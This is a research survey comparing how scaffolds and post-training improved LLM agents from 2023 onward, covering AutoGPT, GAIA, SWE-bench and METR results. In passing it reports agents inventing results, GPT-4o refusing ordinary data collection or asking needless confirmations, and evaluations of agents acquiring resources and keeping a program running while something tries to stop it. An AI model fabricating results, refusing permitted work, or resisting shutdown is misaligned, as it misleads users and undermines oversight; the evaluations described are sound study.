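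Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes this newer view and shows that success curves can't establish it either. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 20% risk. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the surviving runs is only 3%, even though the risk within each task never changed.

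Zhao also ran four experiments in which two reasoning models did the same first steps as part of a shorter or a longer task. The models were less accurate on those steps in the longer task every time. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt. So you can't predict performance on long tasks by raising a success rate measured on short ones to the power of $n$.

### The same failures in later frameworks

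Piltch and Corin each described a handful of runs, too few to show how common any failure was. Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, tested newer scaffolds and models more systematically. They ran three open-source frameworks on 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling. TaskWeaver makes a plan, writes code for each step and runs it. MetaGPT imitates a software company, with a fixed procedure for passing work from one role to the next. AutoGen has several agents work out a solution in conversation. Each framework ran once with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and once with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

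| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| MetaGPT | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| AutoGen | 38.2% | 50.0% |

Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. The researchers had left out tasks that no agent could solve, so the success rate would have been lower if they had included those tasks.

Three of them read the logs of the failed runs and sorted the causes by phase:

- **Planning.** The agent splits the task up badly, plans steps it has no means of carrying out, or fails to learn from an error and repeats the same sub-task in an infinite loop.
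- **Execution.** It doesn't use a tool it has, writes faulty code, or runs the code in an environment where a file or package is missing.
- **Response.** It loses part of the conversation because the text no longer fits in the window, gives the answer in the wrong format, or runs out of turns.

In one failed run, the agent looked for a column in a table and got an error because the column's name contained an extra space. It tried to fetch the whole row instead and got an empty result. It kept failing in this way until it reached the turn limit. More turns might not have helped much, since TaskWeaver's success rate rose quickly between the third and tenth rounds and hardly at all after that.

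The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, did better than GPT-4o in all three frameworks, so using the stronger model didn't help. Most of the difference comes from web crawling, where GPT-4o solved 8 of 36 tasks across the three frameworks combined and GPT-4o mini solved 14. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes made a valid plan and then stopped, either to ask for confirmation it didn't need or because it refused to collect data from websites. With so few tasks, this is weak evidence about the two models in general, but it does show that a model's post-training can suit a scaffold badly.

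### The remedies people proposed in 2023

Commentators in 2023 largely agreed on how the agents failed, but disagreed about whether GPT-4 could do much better with an improved scaffold or agents would need a later model.

Some blamed memory. Latent Space quoted a remark by Karpathy that GPT models don't know their own limits, including their finite context window, and that an unlucky output can send them "off the rails". One user, replying to the release notes for Auto-GPT version 0.4.3, expected everything else to work once the program summarized its history better and the developers fixed the remaining errors. Xiao, like Latent Space, saw no need for a vector database. The maintainer on GitHub warned that a memory system uses tokens and may help only in long runs. A larger context window did not stop repetition by itself. Lu and colleagues still found infinite loops with GPT-4o and GPT-4o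 mini, which can read 128,000 tokens, 16 times as many as the original GPT-4.

Others expected the fixes to come mostly from better code around the model. Latent Space took this view in its reversed "Bitter Lesson", in which software written on top of a model gets results sooner than further training. Omar thought developers would find "guardrails" to keep agents on course. In *On AutoGPT* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the problem of loops "easy enough to fix". He noted that nobody had yet tried the obvious remedies for distraction either. One reader replied that AutoGPT had already loosened GPT-4's limits on memory and information, and expected "a full-on AGI" once its developers learned to prune useless actions and costs came down.

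The maintainer on GitHub claimed more specifically that if AutoGPT passed a test between 30% and 80% of the time, minor changes to the prompt would probably raise that above 95%. But the same page includes a warning that changing a single word can have unpredictable effects elsewhere, so the estimate seems optimistic. Mowshowitz underestimated how hard loops would be to fix, at least in general-purpose frameworks, where they were still common enough two years later for Lu and colleagues to list them.

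Mowshowitz expected tinkering with agents to reveal which things were hard for the model itself and which "only require the right scaffolding". He and Sarah Constantin, another writer, disagreed about whether scaffolding could give AI the ability to hold on to a goal as its picture of the world changes. Constantin thought AI was nowhere near having this ability, and didn't expect an AI agent capable enough to threaten humanity in the 2020s. Mowshowitz thought that years of work on code around the model could supply it. Neither view has had a clean test yet, because developers changed the models and the code together.

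Piltch thought the agents were too autonomous. A web designer given as little information as he gave AutoGPT would have asked questions, but the program made up a "team of experienced developers" and carried on. He wanted agents to ask follow-up questions and let users correct them along the way. AutoGPT did accept comments between steps, but this helped little in Corin's runs, where the model twice ignored what he typed. Agents can also ask too much, as GPT-4o did with its needless requests for confirmation. Mowshowitz predicted that the most useful agents would for a while be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded", with a human in the loop. His prediction has held up well for the years before agents could work unattended.

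The last proposal was to wait for better models. "If the language models get better, the autonomous agents will get better too", Piltch wrote. Latent Space, though confident in software, had conceded that reliable planning would probably need a stronger model. Xiao blamed AutoGPT's loops partly on its short list of commands and partly on GPT-4's limited ability to divide a problem into parts. Mowshowitz forecast that agents built on GPT-5 would be "much more robust". Of the four remedies, this one has the best record so far, and METR's comparison of failed runs supports it. But the agents of 2026 also have different scaffolds, so their success alone doesn't show that a better model was all the earlier agents needed.

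### How long people thought it would take

Mowshowitz guessed that agents would start to matter economically once they could use something like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if such a model was slow to arrive. This was too early, at least for software. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that coding agents "got really good" in November 2025, two years and seven months after *On AutoGPT*.

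Matt Rickard, in *Autonomous LLM Agents Are At Least 10 Years Out*, erred in the other direction. His forecast from 2023 was about complete autonomy, and part of his argument was cost. A prompt of 8,000 tokens at \$0.05 per thousand costs \$0.40, so an agent that made one call every second of a working year would cost

$$\$0.40 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}087 = \$3{,}005{,}280.$$

Xiao estimated that a single call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds, which would cut the bill to a tenth of that. Rickard also said that agents lacked isolated environments for running code, rules about what they may do, and ways to debug long runs. He recommended that agents write code instead of commands in ordinary language. Later coding agents work much as he recommended, but the ten-year forecast proved wrong for software within three years.

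Latent Space compared the agents of 2023 to self-driving cars in about 2015. It expected people to hand over some of the steering during the next decade, then the monitoring, and finally the job of stepping in when something goes wrong. In programming, people have handed over the first two much faster than it expected.

Karpathy, who had called AutoGPT the next frontier of prompt engineering, became more sceptical as the industry became more excited. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Agents Are Not There Yet* (2025), he complained that nobody could tell an agent something and expect it to remember. By March 2026 he had built "autoresearch", in which an agent keeps improving a piece of code by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that he planned to have many such agents work together, with humans "(optionally)" contributing "on the edges". His doubts in 2025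 fairly described what agents lacked, but gave little indication of how soon he would let one work alone.

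## What tests measured in 2023

Within three months of AutoGPT's release, Yang, Yue and He (*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, 2023) had run four models in the same AutoGPT-style loop and counted how often each succeeded. Two more studies followed later that year, one on questions that people find easy and one on realistic computer work.

### Four models in one loop

Yang and colleagues used ALFWorld, the game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. A WebShop instruction might ask for a folding faux-leather storage box of a certain size for less than \$160. A purchase succeeds only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all match the instruction.

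The agent received each task as its goal and each possible action as a tool. Describing the tools without examples worked badly, so the researchers added one to three short examples of tool use, which AutoGPT's own prompt lacked. They tested the agent on the first 50 WebShop instructions and the same 134 ALFWorld games that the ReAct experiments used.

They also tried adding "additional opinions" from small models, each of which had learned one of the tasks by imitation. At every step, the scaffold inserted the relevant model's preferred action into the prompt, with a request to treat it as a reference and judge independently. On WebShop, they also tried inserting the model's top five choices.

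| Model in the loop | WebShop | WebShop, one opinion | WebShop, five opinions | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, one opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 30% | 32% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 24% | 22% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% | 23% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna | 0% | – | – | 0% | – |

The small trained models scored 23% on WebShop and 31% on ALFWorld by themselves.

With the loop held fixed, the score depended heavily on the model. On ALFWorld, GPT-4 won 65 games and GPT-3.5 won 10, a gap far too large to be luck. On WebShop the gap was only 12 purchases to 6, and some of that could be chance. Vicuna, an open model, scored zero because it couldn't produce replies in the format the program needed.

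The weaker models were also worse at detecting their own failures. The GPT-3.5 agent ended 87% of its ALFWorld games within the step limit but succeeded in fewer than 8%. On WebShop, Claude bought something 96% of the time, and 15% of those purchases were correct, compared with 68% and 35% for GPT-4.

The small model's opinions nearly doubled GPT-3.5's score on WebShop, to 23%, and with five of them it almost caught up with GPT-4 working alone. But the small model also scored 23% by itself, so GPT-3.5 may have done little more than follow its advice. GPT-4 with five opinions did better than either GPT-4 or the small model alone, so the combination added something there. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a random action as its opinion, its success rate fell to 6%, from 12% without opinions.

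On ALFWorld the small model often got stuck repeating the same suggestion. In one game the task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. Without advice, GPT-3.5 looked at shelf 2, found a credit card and a pen, and went on to shelf 3. In the run with advice, the small model suggested going to shelf 2 when the agent was already there. GPT-3.5 went to shelf 2 again and wrote in its "criticism" field that it should have been more thorough the first time. GPT-4 was better at ignoring bad advice. When it had found the soap it was supposed to clean, the small model suggested putting down a hand towel. GPT-4 wrote that the suggestion was irrelevant and picked up the soap.

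These figures allow a small version of the test that could separate the effects of better models and better scaffolds, because they include each improvement without the other. On WebShop, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 added 12 points, and giving GPT-3.5 one opinion added 8. Doing both added 18, slightly less than the sum. On ALFWorld, the better model added 41 points and the opinion took away 4.5, but doing both added 44. There, the opinion was useful only to a model that could judge it. The samples are too small to put much weight on the exact numbers. An opinion is also an unusual scaffold because it comes from a second model trained on the same task, so the results are weak evidence of whether cleverer prompts or a better procedure would have helped.

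### Questions that are easy for people

In November, researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project released GAIA, a test for general AI assistants (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023). It has 466 questions, each with one short answer that a program can check. Many require searching the web or reading an attached file. Two more people independently answered each new question to make sure it had only one correct answer. People got 92% right overall.

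A typical question at Level 1, the easiest of three levels, is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The person who wrote the question needed only a web browser to find the site, locate the trial, check its dates and get the answer, 90. This took eight steps and eight minutes. Level 2 questions usually take five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools.

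Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 inside AutoGPT, and GPT-4 with plugins, which were ChatGPT add-ons for tasks such as browsing and calculation. AutoGPT chose its own tools, but in the plugin runs a researcher picked the tools that seemed most useful for each question. The paper therefore treats the plugin score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do if it chose its tools well.

| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All 466 |
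|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7.0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91.7% |

The paper gives scores by level, and the last column weights them by the number of questions. For AutoGPT this is

$$\frac{146 \times 14.4 + 245 \times 0.4 + 75 \times 0}{466} \approx 4.7.$$

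That is 22 correct answers, against about 20 for GPT-4 with no tools. *MMAC-Copilot* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists averages of 5% for AutoGPT and 4% for GPT-4 on the 300 questions whose answers the GAIA team kept private, a difference of three questions. AutoGPT's loop therefore added almost nothing to GPT-4's average score on this test.

AutoGPT did better than plain GPT-4 at Level 1 but worse at Level 2, a difference hidden by the average. At Level 1 it answered about 21 questions correctly and GPT-4 about 13, though Mialon and colleagues call AutoGPT's results disappointing even there. At Level 2 it answered one, while GPT-4 alone answered about six. GPT-4 could sometimes answer from memory questions that people had needed the web for, and AutoGPT's loop seems to have lost some of those answers. AutoGPT took an average of 7.6 minutes at Level 1 and 11.7 at Level 2, slightly longer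 than people did, whereas GPT-4 alone took about ten seconds.

GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, improved on the original GPT-4 more without tools than AutoGPT did with them. GPT-4 with plugins improved much more than either. One question was which city a collection of Vietnamese moth specimens ended up in. GPT-4 alone replied that it couldn't browse the internet. With browsing, it ran a single search and found a catalogue with the Zoological Institute in St Petersburg in its title.

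Other failures had nothing to do with tools. In one puzzle, somebody has taken a Rubik's cube apart and lost a piece with two coloured faces. The clues rule out every piece but one:

1. A piece with two colours is an edge piece, and a cube has 12 of them.
2. All the blue pieces are there. Four edges have a blue face, so eight remain.
3. The four pieces next to the orange centre are there. One of them is partly blue and already excluded, so five remain.
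4. For every orange piece found, the one on the opposite face is there too. Red is opposite orange, which excludes three more edges and leaves green-white and green-yellow.
5. All the green pieces that border yellow are there, so the missing piece is green and white.

GPT-4 went through the clues and correctly wrote that the red pieces opposite the orange ones had been found. It then answered "Red, Yellow", a mistake that a web browser would not have prevented.

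### Twelve realistic tasks

ARC Evals, which later became METR, wanted to know whether an agent could get money and computers and keep itself running without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, December 2023) reported on four agents that each tried 12 tasks once. Three ran on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. A person watched every run and overrode the model when it refused a task, but otherwise gave almost no help.

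Nine of the 48 runs succeeded completely, all on the simplest tasks: finding a password in a file system, looking up a figure on Wikipedia, listing the most-read BBC articles and making a phone call through an online service. No agent completed any task that required setting up and debugging software over many steps, such as installing an open language model on a rented server.

The agents usually made a sensible plan and carried out many of its steps, but they failed when something went wrong. For one agent, more than half of the failed tasks ended with it repeating itself. Others invented results, including names and email addresses, or misdiagnosed errors, for example by blaming a faulty password when the mistake was in their own code. When an agent handed part of its task to a fresh copy of the model, it often left out information the copy needed.

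Agents were much more likely to recover from an error when the error message was clear. In one run, a server refused a login because the permissions on a key file were too open. The agent read the message, changed the permissions and tried again. The share of errors an agent fixes therefore depends partly on the feedback it gets from its environment.

Two of the GPT-4 agents had a context window of 32,000 tokens, four times the standard size, and kept their history in the prompt instead of in a vector memory. One of them still got stuck in loops on several tasks, which is more evidence that forgetting wasn't the only cause of looping.

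The study also contains two rough comparisons of models and scaffolds. Its results table identifies the agents only by number, but readers can work out which is which from the runs described elsewhere in the paper. The released version of GPT-4 completed two tasks in a minimal scaffold that offered only a command line and a place to write out its reasoning. It completed four in a larger scaffold that added a web browser, search and the option to delegate. Both extra tasks involved reading web pages, and the researchers had used one of them in developing the browser.

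An early version of GPT-4 completed only one task in nearly the same large scaffold, though with a shorter context window. OpenAI later fine-tuned the model to be more helpful and less harmful, and Kinniment and colleagues suggest that this post-training may have accidentally made it a better agent. Each task was attempted only once, so either difference in results could easily be luck.

### A bad scaffold or a weak model

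Yang and colleagues' model swap produced the clearest result of the three studies. GPT-4 did much better than its rivals in that loop, but it still lost half its ALFWorld games. The swap doesn't show why, and the loop itself may have limited GPT-4's performance.

Results from the ReAct loop give some support for this. Yao and colleagues had averaged 57% on the same 134 games with PaLM, an older model. On WebShop they reached 40% over 500 instructions, while GPT-4 in the AutoGPT-style loop reached 24% and human experts reached 60%. But the ReAct prompt for ALFWorld included complete worked examples of the same type of chore, while GPT-4 got only short examples of how to use the tools. Yang and colleagues also stopped each game after 35 steps, which is too few for the longest ones. The ReAct figures may not be entirely reliable either, since *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) mentions difficulty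 reproducing them.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), another study from that summer, attributed agents' failures mainly to the models' weak long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction following. It ran 27 models through one plain loop in eight environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop, and found a large gap between the best commercial models and the open ones. Only two older models, with windows of 2,048 tokens, ran out of room for the history. Liu and colleagues judged that even GPT-4 was not yet a practically usable agent. Because they tested only one loop, their results don't show how much better any model would do in another.

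GAIA's plugin runs used different tools, had a person choose them, and went through ChatGPT instead of the API, so the model may also have been slightly different. Any of these differences could explain the increase in score from 5% to 15%.

Later work raised scores by improving both the scaffold and the model. Song and colleagues list two scaffolds from 2024, built around versions of GPT-4, that reached about 25% on GAIA. With ReAct prompting, a model with only 7 billion weights scored 31% on ALFWorld and 20% on WebShop. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, used reinforcement learning to raise these scores to 96% and 83%.

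## Better scaffolds and better post-training around GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

Other scaffolds soon overtook AutoGPT's 5% on GAIA. FRIDAY reached 24% on the same private questions in February 2024, and MMAC-Copilot later reached 26%. Both ran on GPT-4, so at first sight better scaffolds had made the same model about five times as successful.

### GAIA after AutoGPT

FRIDAY and MMAC-Copilot didn't use quite the same model as AutoGPT. In *OS-Copilot*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2024) ran FRIDAY on OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Song and colleagues used that version for MMAC-Copilot too, together with a GPT-4 model that could read images and Google's Gemini for video. The GAIA results list AutoGPT's model as plain GPT-4, separately from GPT-4 Turbo.

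| System | Main model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | GPT-4 | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.0% |
| AutoGPT | GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| No scaffold | GPT-4 Turbo | 9.7% | 6.9% | 0% | 6.7% |
| FRIDAY without practice | GPT-4 Turbo | 36.6% | 17.6% | 6.1% | about 22% |
| FRIDAY | GPT-4 Turbo | 40.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 24.3% |
| MMAC-Copilot | GPT-4 Turbo | 45.2% | 20.8% | 6.1% | 25.9% |

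Without a scaffold, the newer model scored less than three points higher than the old one, so most of the rise must have depended on the software around the model. But the table doesn't include AutoGPT with GPT-4 Turbo, which would be the most useful comparison. GPT-4 Turbo could read 128,000 tokens, so it might have gained more inside AutoGPT's loop, where context space was short, than it did when answering alone. GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins had already scored about 15%, which suggests that a good part of FRIDAY's lead over the bare model came just from being able to open a web page or run code.

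FRIDAY first splits a request into sub-tasks. For each of them, it then goes through these steps:

1. It searches its collection of tools for one that fits. If it finds none, the model writes a new tool in Python.
2. It runs the tool.
3. It calls the model again to judge, from the output and the state of the computer, whether the sub-task is complete.
4. If the answer is no, the model uses that criticism to correct the tool or the command. It gets up to three attempts.

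AutoGPT's model also wrote criticism, but before the command ran. FRIDAY's criticism comes after the result, so it can catch an upload that never happened. Wu and colleagues credit this difference for FRIDAY's lead over AutoGPT. But they didn't run FRIDAY without the critic, and the two systems also differ in model and tools, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

They did test the effect of practice. FRIDAY started with four hand-made tools and wrote nine more while working on GAIA's public questions. Without those nine, it still scored about 22%. Practice made far more difference on a set of 20 spreadsheet tasks, where FRIDAY at first solved none. After setting itself ten exercises and keeping eight of the tools it wrote for them, it solved 12 of the 20. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. A rival scaffold designed for spreadsheets solved 11 with GPT-4, so FRIDAY after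 practice did about as well as a specialized system.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft, provides better evidence about planning and loop detection. It describes a team of agents in which a lead agent directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The lead agent keeps a written record of known facts, facts to look up and the current plan. Before every step it answers five questions, including whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress. If its count of stalled steps goes above two, it considers what went wrong and makes a new plan. BabyAGI had no such check, which is why it kept researching the weather after it had written the report.

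With GPT-4o, this system scored 32% on GAIA's private questions. Fourney and colleagues then replaced the lead agent with one that only chose who should act next, and performance on the public questions fell by 31%. The model stayed the same, so the loss came from the scaffold. They also tried using OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, for the planning and the code. The private score rose to 38%, but both private scores have a margin of error of more than five points, so the improvement could be luck.

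Developers can also overfit a scaffold to its test. The same team debugged Magentic-One on about half the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. It solved 35.1% of those tasks and 30.5% of the rest, and the team concluded that they had overfitted it at least mildly. The gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the risk applies to any scaffold that developers improve by reading its failures, including FRIDAY, which practised on GAIA questions.

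### SWE-bench and SWE-agent

Programming offers a cleaner comparison, because one team ran the same version of GPT-4 Turbo in three set-ups. The team used *SWE-bench*, a test that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real GitHub issues, which are bug reports and feature requests.

SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 proposed code changes to 12 popular Python projects. It includes only changes that the project accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. The tests were run before and after each change, and only changes that made at least one failing test pass were kept, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, and has to produce its own change. It succeeds only if all the associated tests pass, including those that check that older features still work.

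The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average human fix edits 33 of them. No model of the time could read that much at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick files by matching words from the issue. They put as many of those files as would fit into the prompt and had the model write its answer in one go. Claude 2 solved just under 2% of the tasks this way, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3%. With room for 27,000 tokens of files, the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. But increasing the context from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens lowered Claude 2's score from 1.96% to 1.22%, because the models had trouble finding the relevant lines among so many others.

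A person fixing a bug would open files, run the program and try things out. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, let the model do the same. Their agent uses the ReAct loop, with one thought and one command per step, but they redesigned the commands and the feedback. They compared a language model to a new kind of computer user, whose needs differ from those of a person. The main changes were these:

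- **Searching.** A search returns a short list of at most 50 matches. If there are more, the model gets a request to narrow the search instead of pages of results.
- **Reading.** Opening a file shows 100 lines with line numbers, and says how many lines lie above and below.
- **Editing.** One command replaces a range of lines and then displays the new version. Before accepting the edit, the scaffold runs a linter, a program that detects errors such as a missing bracket. It rejects a faulty edit and shows the model what was wrong.
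- **History.** The scaffold shortens all but the last five results to a single line each. After the model recovers from a badly formatted reply, the scaffold deletes all but the first of the error messages.

The model also gets a message when a command prints nothing, confirming that the command ran successfully and produced no output. On an ordinary Linux command line, successful commands often print nothing, so a model may not know whether anything happened.

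The team compared the set-ups on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained bug fixes.

| Set-up | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Word search and a single answer | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% | – |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | 13.0% |

With GPT-4 Turbo, putting the model in a simple loop added about eight points, and redesigning the interface added seven more. On all 2,294 tasks, SWE-agent solved 12.5%, nearly ten times as many as the single-answer method. The paper also gives a larger figure for the interface, 10.7 points, but that compares SWE-agent, which had a worked example in its prompt, with a command-line agent that didn't. When neither had the example, SWE-agent scored 16.3% and the command-line agent 7.3%, a difference of nine points.

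Models can rank differently in different scaffolds. Claude 3 Opus did better than GPT-4 Turbo with the single-answer method but worse in SWE-agent. The team developed SWE-agent's interface by watching GPT-4 Turbo fail and fixing what went wrong, so it may have compensated for that model's weaknesses better than Claude's.

To find out which changes mattered, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues altered them one at a time, again with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks.

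| Version of SWE-agent | Solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Editing command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows results one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history of results | 15.0% |

A difference of three points is only nine tasks, so some of these effects may be noise. Without the editing command, the agent solved 23 fewer tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance. The search that shows one result at a time, modeled on how people search in a code editor, did worse than no special search at all. People glance at a few matches and stop, but the model went through every one and used up its budget or its context window. The results for this search and for the full history also show that giving the model more text to read can lower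 the score.

The agent still repeated mistakes after the redesign. In just over half of the runs on the full benchmark, the model made at least one edit that the linter rejected. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance dropped to 57.2% after one failed edit. This is consistent with a later finding by Sinha and colleagues that mistakes in the prompt make further mistakes more likely. Runs of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the failures on SWE-bench Lite, according to an automatic classification that agreed with the researchers' own labels 87% of the time. In about half of the failures, the agent produced a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and a better editor would have helped little with those.

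The team capped each run at \$4 but suspected that a higher limit would not have changed the score much. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps and cost \$1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and \$2.52. The team later published mini-SWE-agent, a far simpler program that does without most of these special commands.

### Measuring a scaffold in training computation

A gain of seven points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 18 on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring each gain by the extra training computation the model would need to improve by the same amount.

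Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ scores $p$ on some test, and with a scaffold it scores $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the computation needed to train a similar model that scores $p^*$ without the scaffold. The compute-equivalent gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means that the scaffold is worth as much, on that test, as training with five times the computation.

Their example of an agent scaffold is Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, which borrows from the Monte Carlo tree search that transformed computer Go. While an ordinary agent takes one action and continues from there, LATS tries several, evaluates each using feedback from the environment and the model's own judgment, and spends more effort on the branches that look best. When a branch fails, the model writes down what went wrong for later attempts to use.

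On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about ten times as much computation as GPT-3.5. The scaffold was therefore worth more than a tenfold increase, at least on this test. The cost comes when someone uses the model. LATS could explore eight levels with five candidates at each, and called the model twice per candidate, so one problem took up to

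$$8 \times 5 \times 2 = 80$$

times as much computation as a direct answer. That is a good trade for a few hard problems and a poor one for a service with millions of users. It is also a kind of scaffold that Sutton's essay favours, since it contains little knowledge about programming and improves by searching further.

The figure is rough because OpenAI has not published how much computation it used for either model, and the two differ in other ways. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from LATS at about 400 on HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, but they drew the line between computation and score through only two points. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, estimated about 20 on HumanEval and, by similar reasoning, only about 2 for ReAct. They also warned that researchers tend to publish results on the tasks where their method works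 best, which inflates such estimates. A high estimate can also simply mean that more training barely improves scores on that test.

Davidson and colleagues apply the same measure to training on instructions and human ratings. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained this way, the gain was over 3,900 at following instructions, as judged by human raters. On many standard language tests it was only 1, which means no improvement. They call the first figure too optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model to do well on exactly those ratings. LATS and InstructGPT were never measured on the same tasks, so we can't tell from these numbers whether scaffolds or post-training did more for agents.

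LATS also needs an environment where an agent can submit an answer, learn how it did and try again. An agent can't go back and explore another branch after an action it can't undo, such as sending an email. METR left LATS out of its own comparison of agents because the tasks allowed only one submission.

### METR's comparison of post-training and scaffolds

That comparison, from March 2024, is the most direct test of the two explanations from this period. METR wanted to know how much more capable a model might become after a safety evaluation if someone trained it further or gave it better tools. It varied the post-training while keeping the scaffold fixed, then did the reverse.

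The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, some from public benchmarks and some that METR wrote itself.

| Kind of task | What the families contain | Tasks | Weight in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and reasoning | GAIA questions, difficult science questions, rough numerical estimates, finding the best input to an unknown function | 151 | 61% |
| Coding and computer systems | Programming puzzles, copying a web game, building a web server, repairing servers, cloning a voice through an online service, keeping a program running while another tries to stop it | 41 | 36% |
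| Cybersecurity | Two beginner-level hacking exercises | 2 | 2% |
| Machine learning | Training an image model to recognize food | 1 | 1% |

Agents tried each task three times if its family had fewer than ten tasks, which gave those families more weight. Every run could use up to 500,000 tokens, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need. Scores had stopped rising by the time runs reached that limit.

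METR used four scaffolds, which followed the development of its own agents over the previous year:

1. **Basic.** A short prompt explains the situation and the format for actions. The agent can run Bash commands, which control a computer through text, and Python code.
2. **Chat.** This version uses OpenAI's chat format and its built-in way of calling tools.
3. **All tools.** It adds tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and viewing images, with better prompts and fewer ways to break.
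4. **All tools with a reward model.** At every step the model proposes eight actions, and a second model chooses among them. METR trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

With the basic scaffold, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had built by post-training that base model, completed 30%. METR then improved the scaffold around the June release. The most elaborate version reached 38%, but the eight-point gain was not statistically significant. Post-training raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold.

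The margins of error are two points for the base model and six for each of the others. If the errors were independent, the two gains would be roughly

$$25 \pm \sqrt{2^2 + 6^2} \approx 25 \pm 6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 8 \pm \sqrt{6^2 + 6^2} \approx 8 \pm 8.5.$$

The agents all did the same tasks, so this is only an approximation. It still shows that the scaffold work may have added anywhere from 0 to 16 points, and that post-training added more than 16 even at the low end of its range.

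METR also ran two open-source scaffolds on the same model, an August 2023 release of AutoGPT and LangChain's version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than the basic loop with Bash and Python. ReAct had done very poorly until METR shortened long outputs and set a time limit on commands. METR concluded that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident. AutoGPT's developers had had four months to improve it by that release, and it had a memory and more commands than the much simpler basic loop, but it still did worse.

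### How far the 25 and 8 points apply to AutoGPT

METR measured the 25-point gain from post-training starting from GPT-4's base model, which AutoGPT never ran on. AutoGPT's first users had the March 2023 release, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. METR tested that release too, but its written results give numbers only for the base model and the June version, so we can't tell how much of the gain came after AutoGPT's launch. The result therefore doesn't show that post-training contributed three times as much as scaffolding to progress since then.

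Other evidence suggests that the improvement after March was real but perhaps modest. Epoch AI describes the June version as an incremental update. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that the June version gave more correct answers than the March version when both were run in a LangChain agent on HotpotQA. But the June version was worse at other tasks. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, mainly because it no longer worked through the steps when the prompt asked for them and called almost every number composite. Chen and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

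METR also spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, which included an example of how an agent should behave. It acknowledged that a better prompt would probably have raised the 5% and narrowed the gap. The score may be low partly because the prompt didn't look enough like the transcript of a competent agent.

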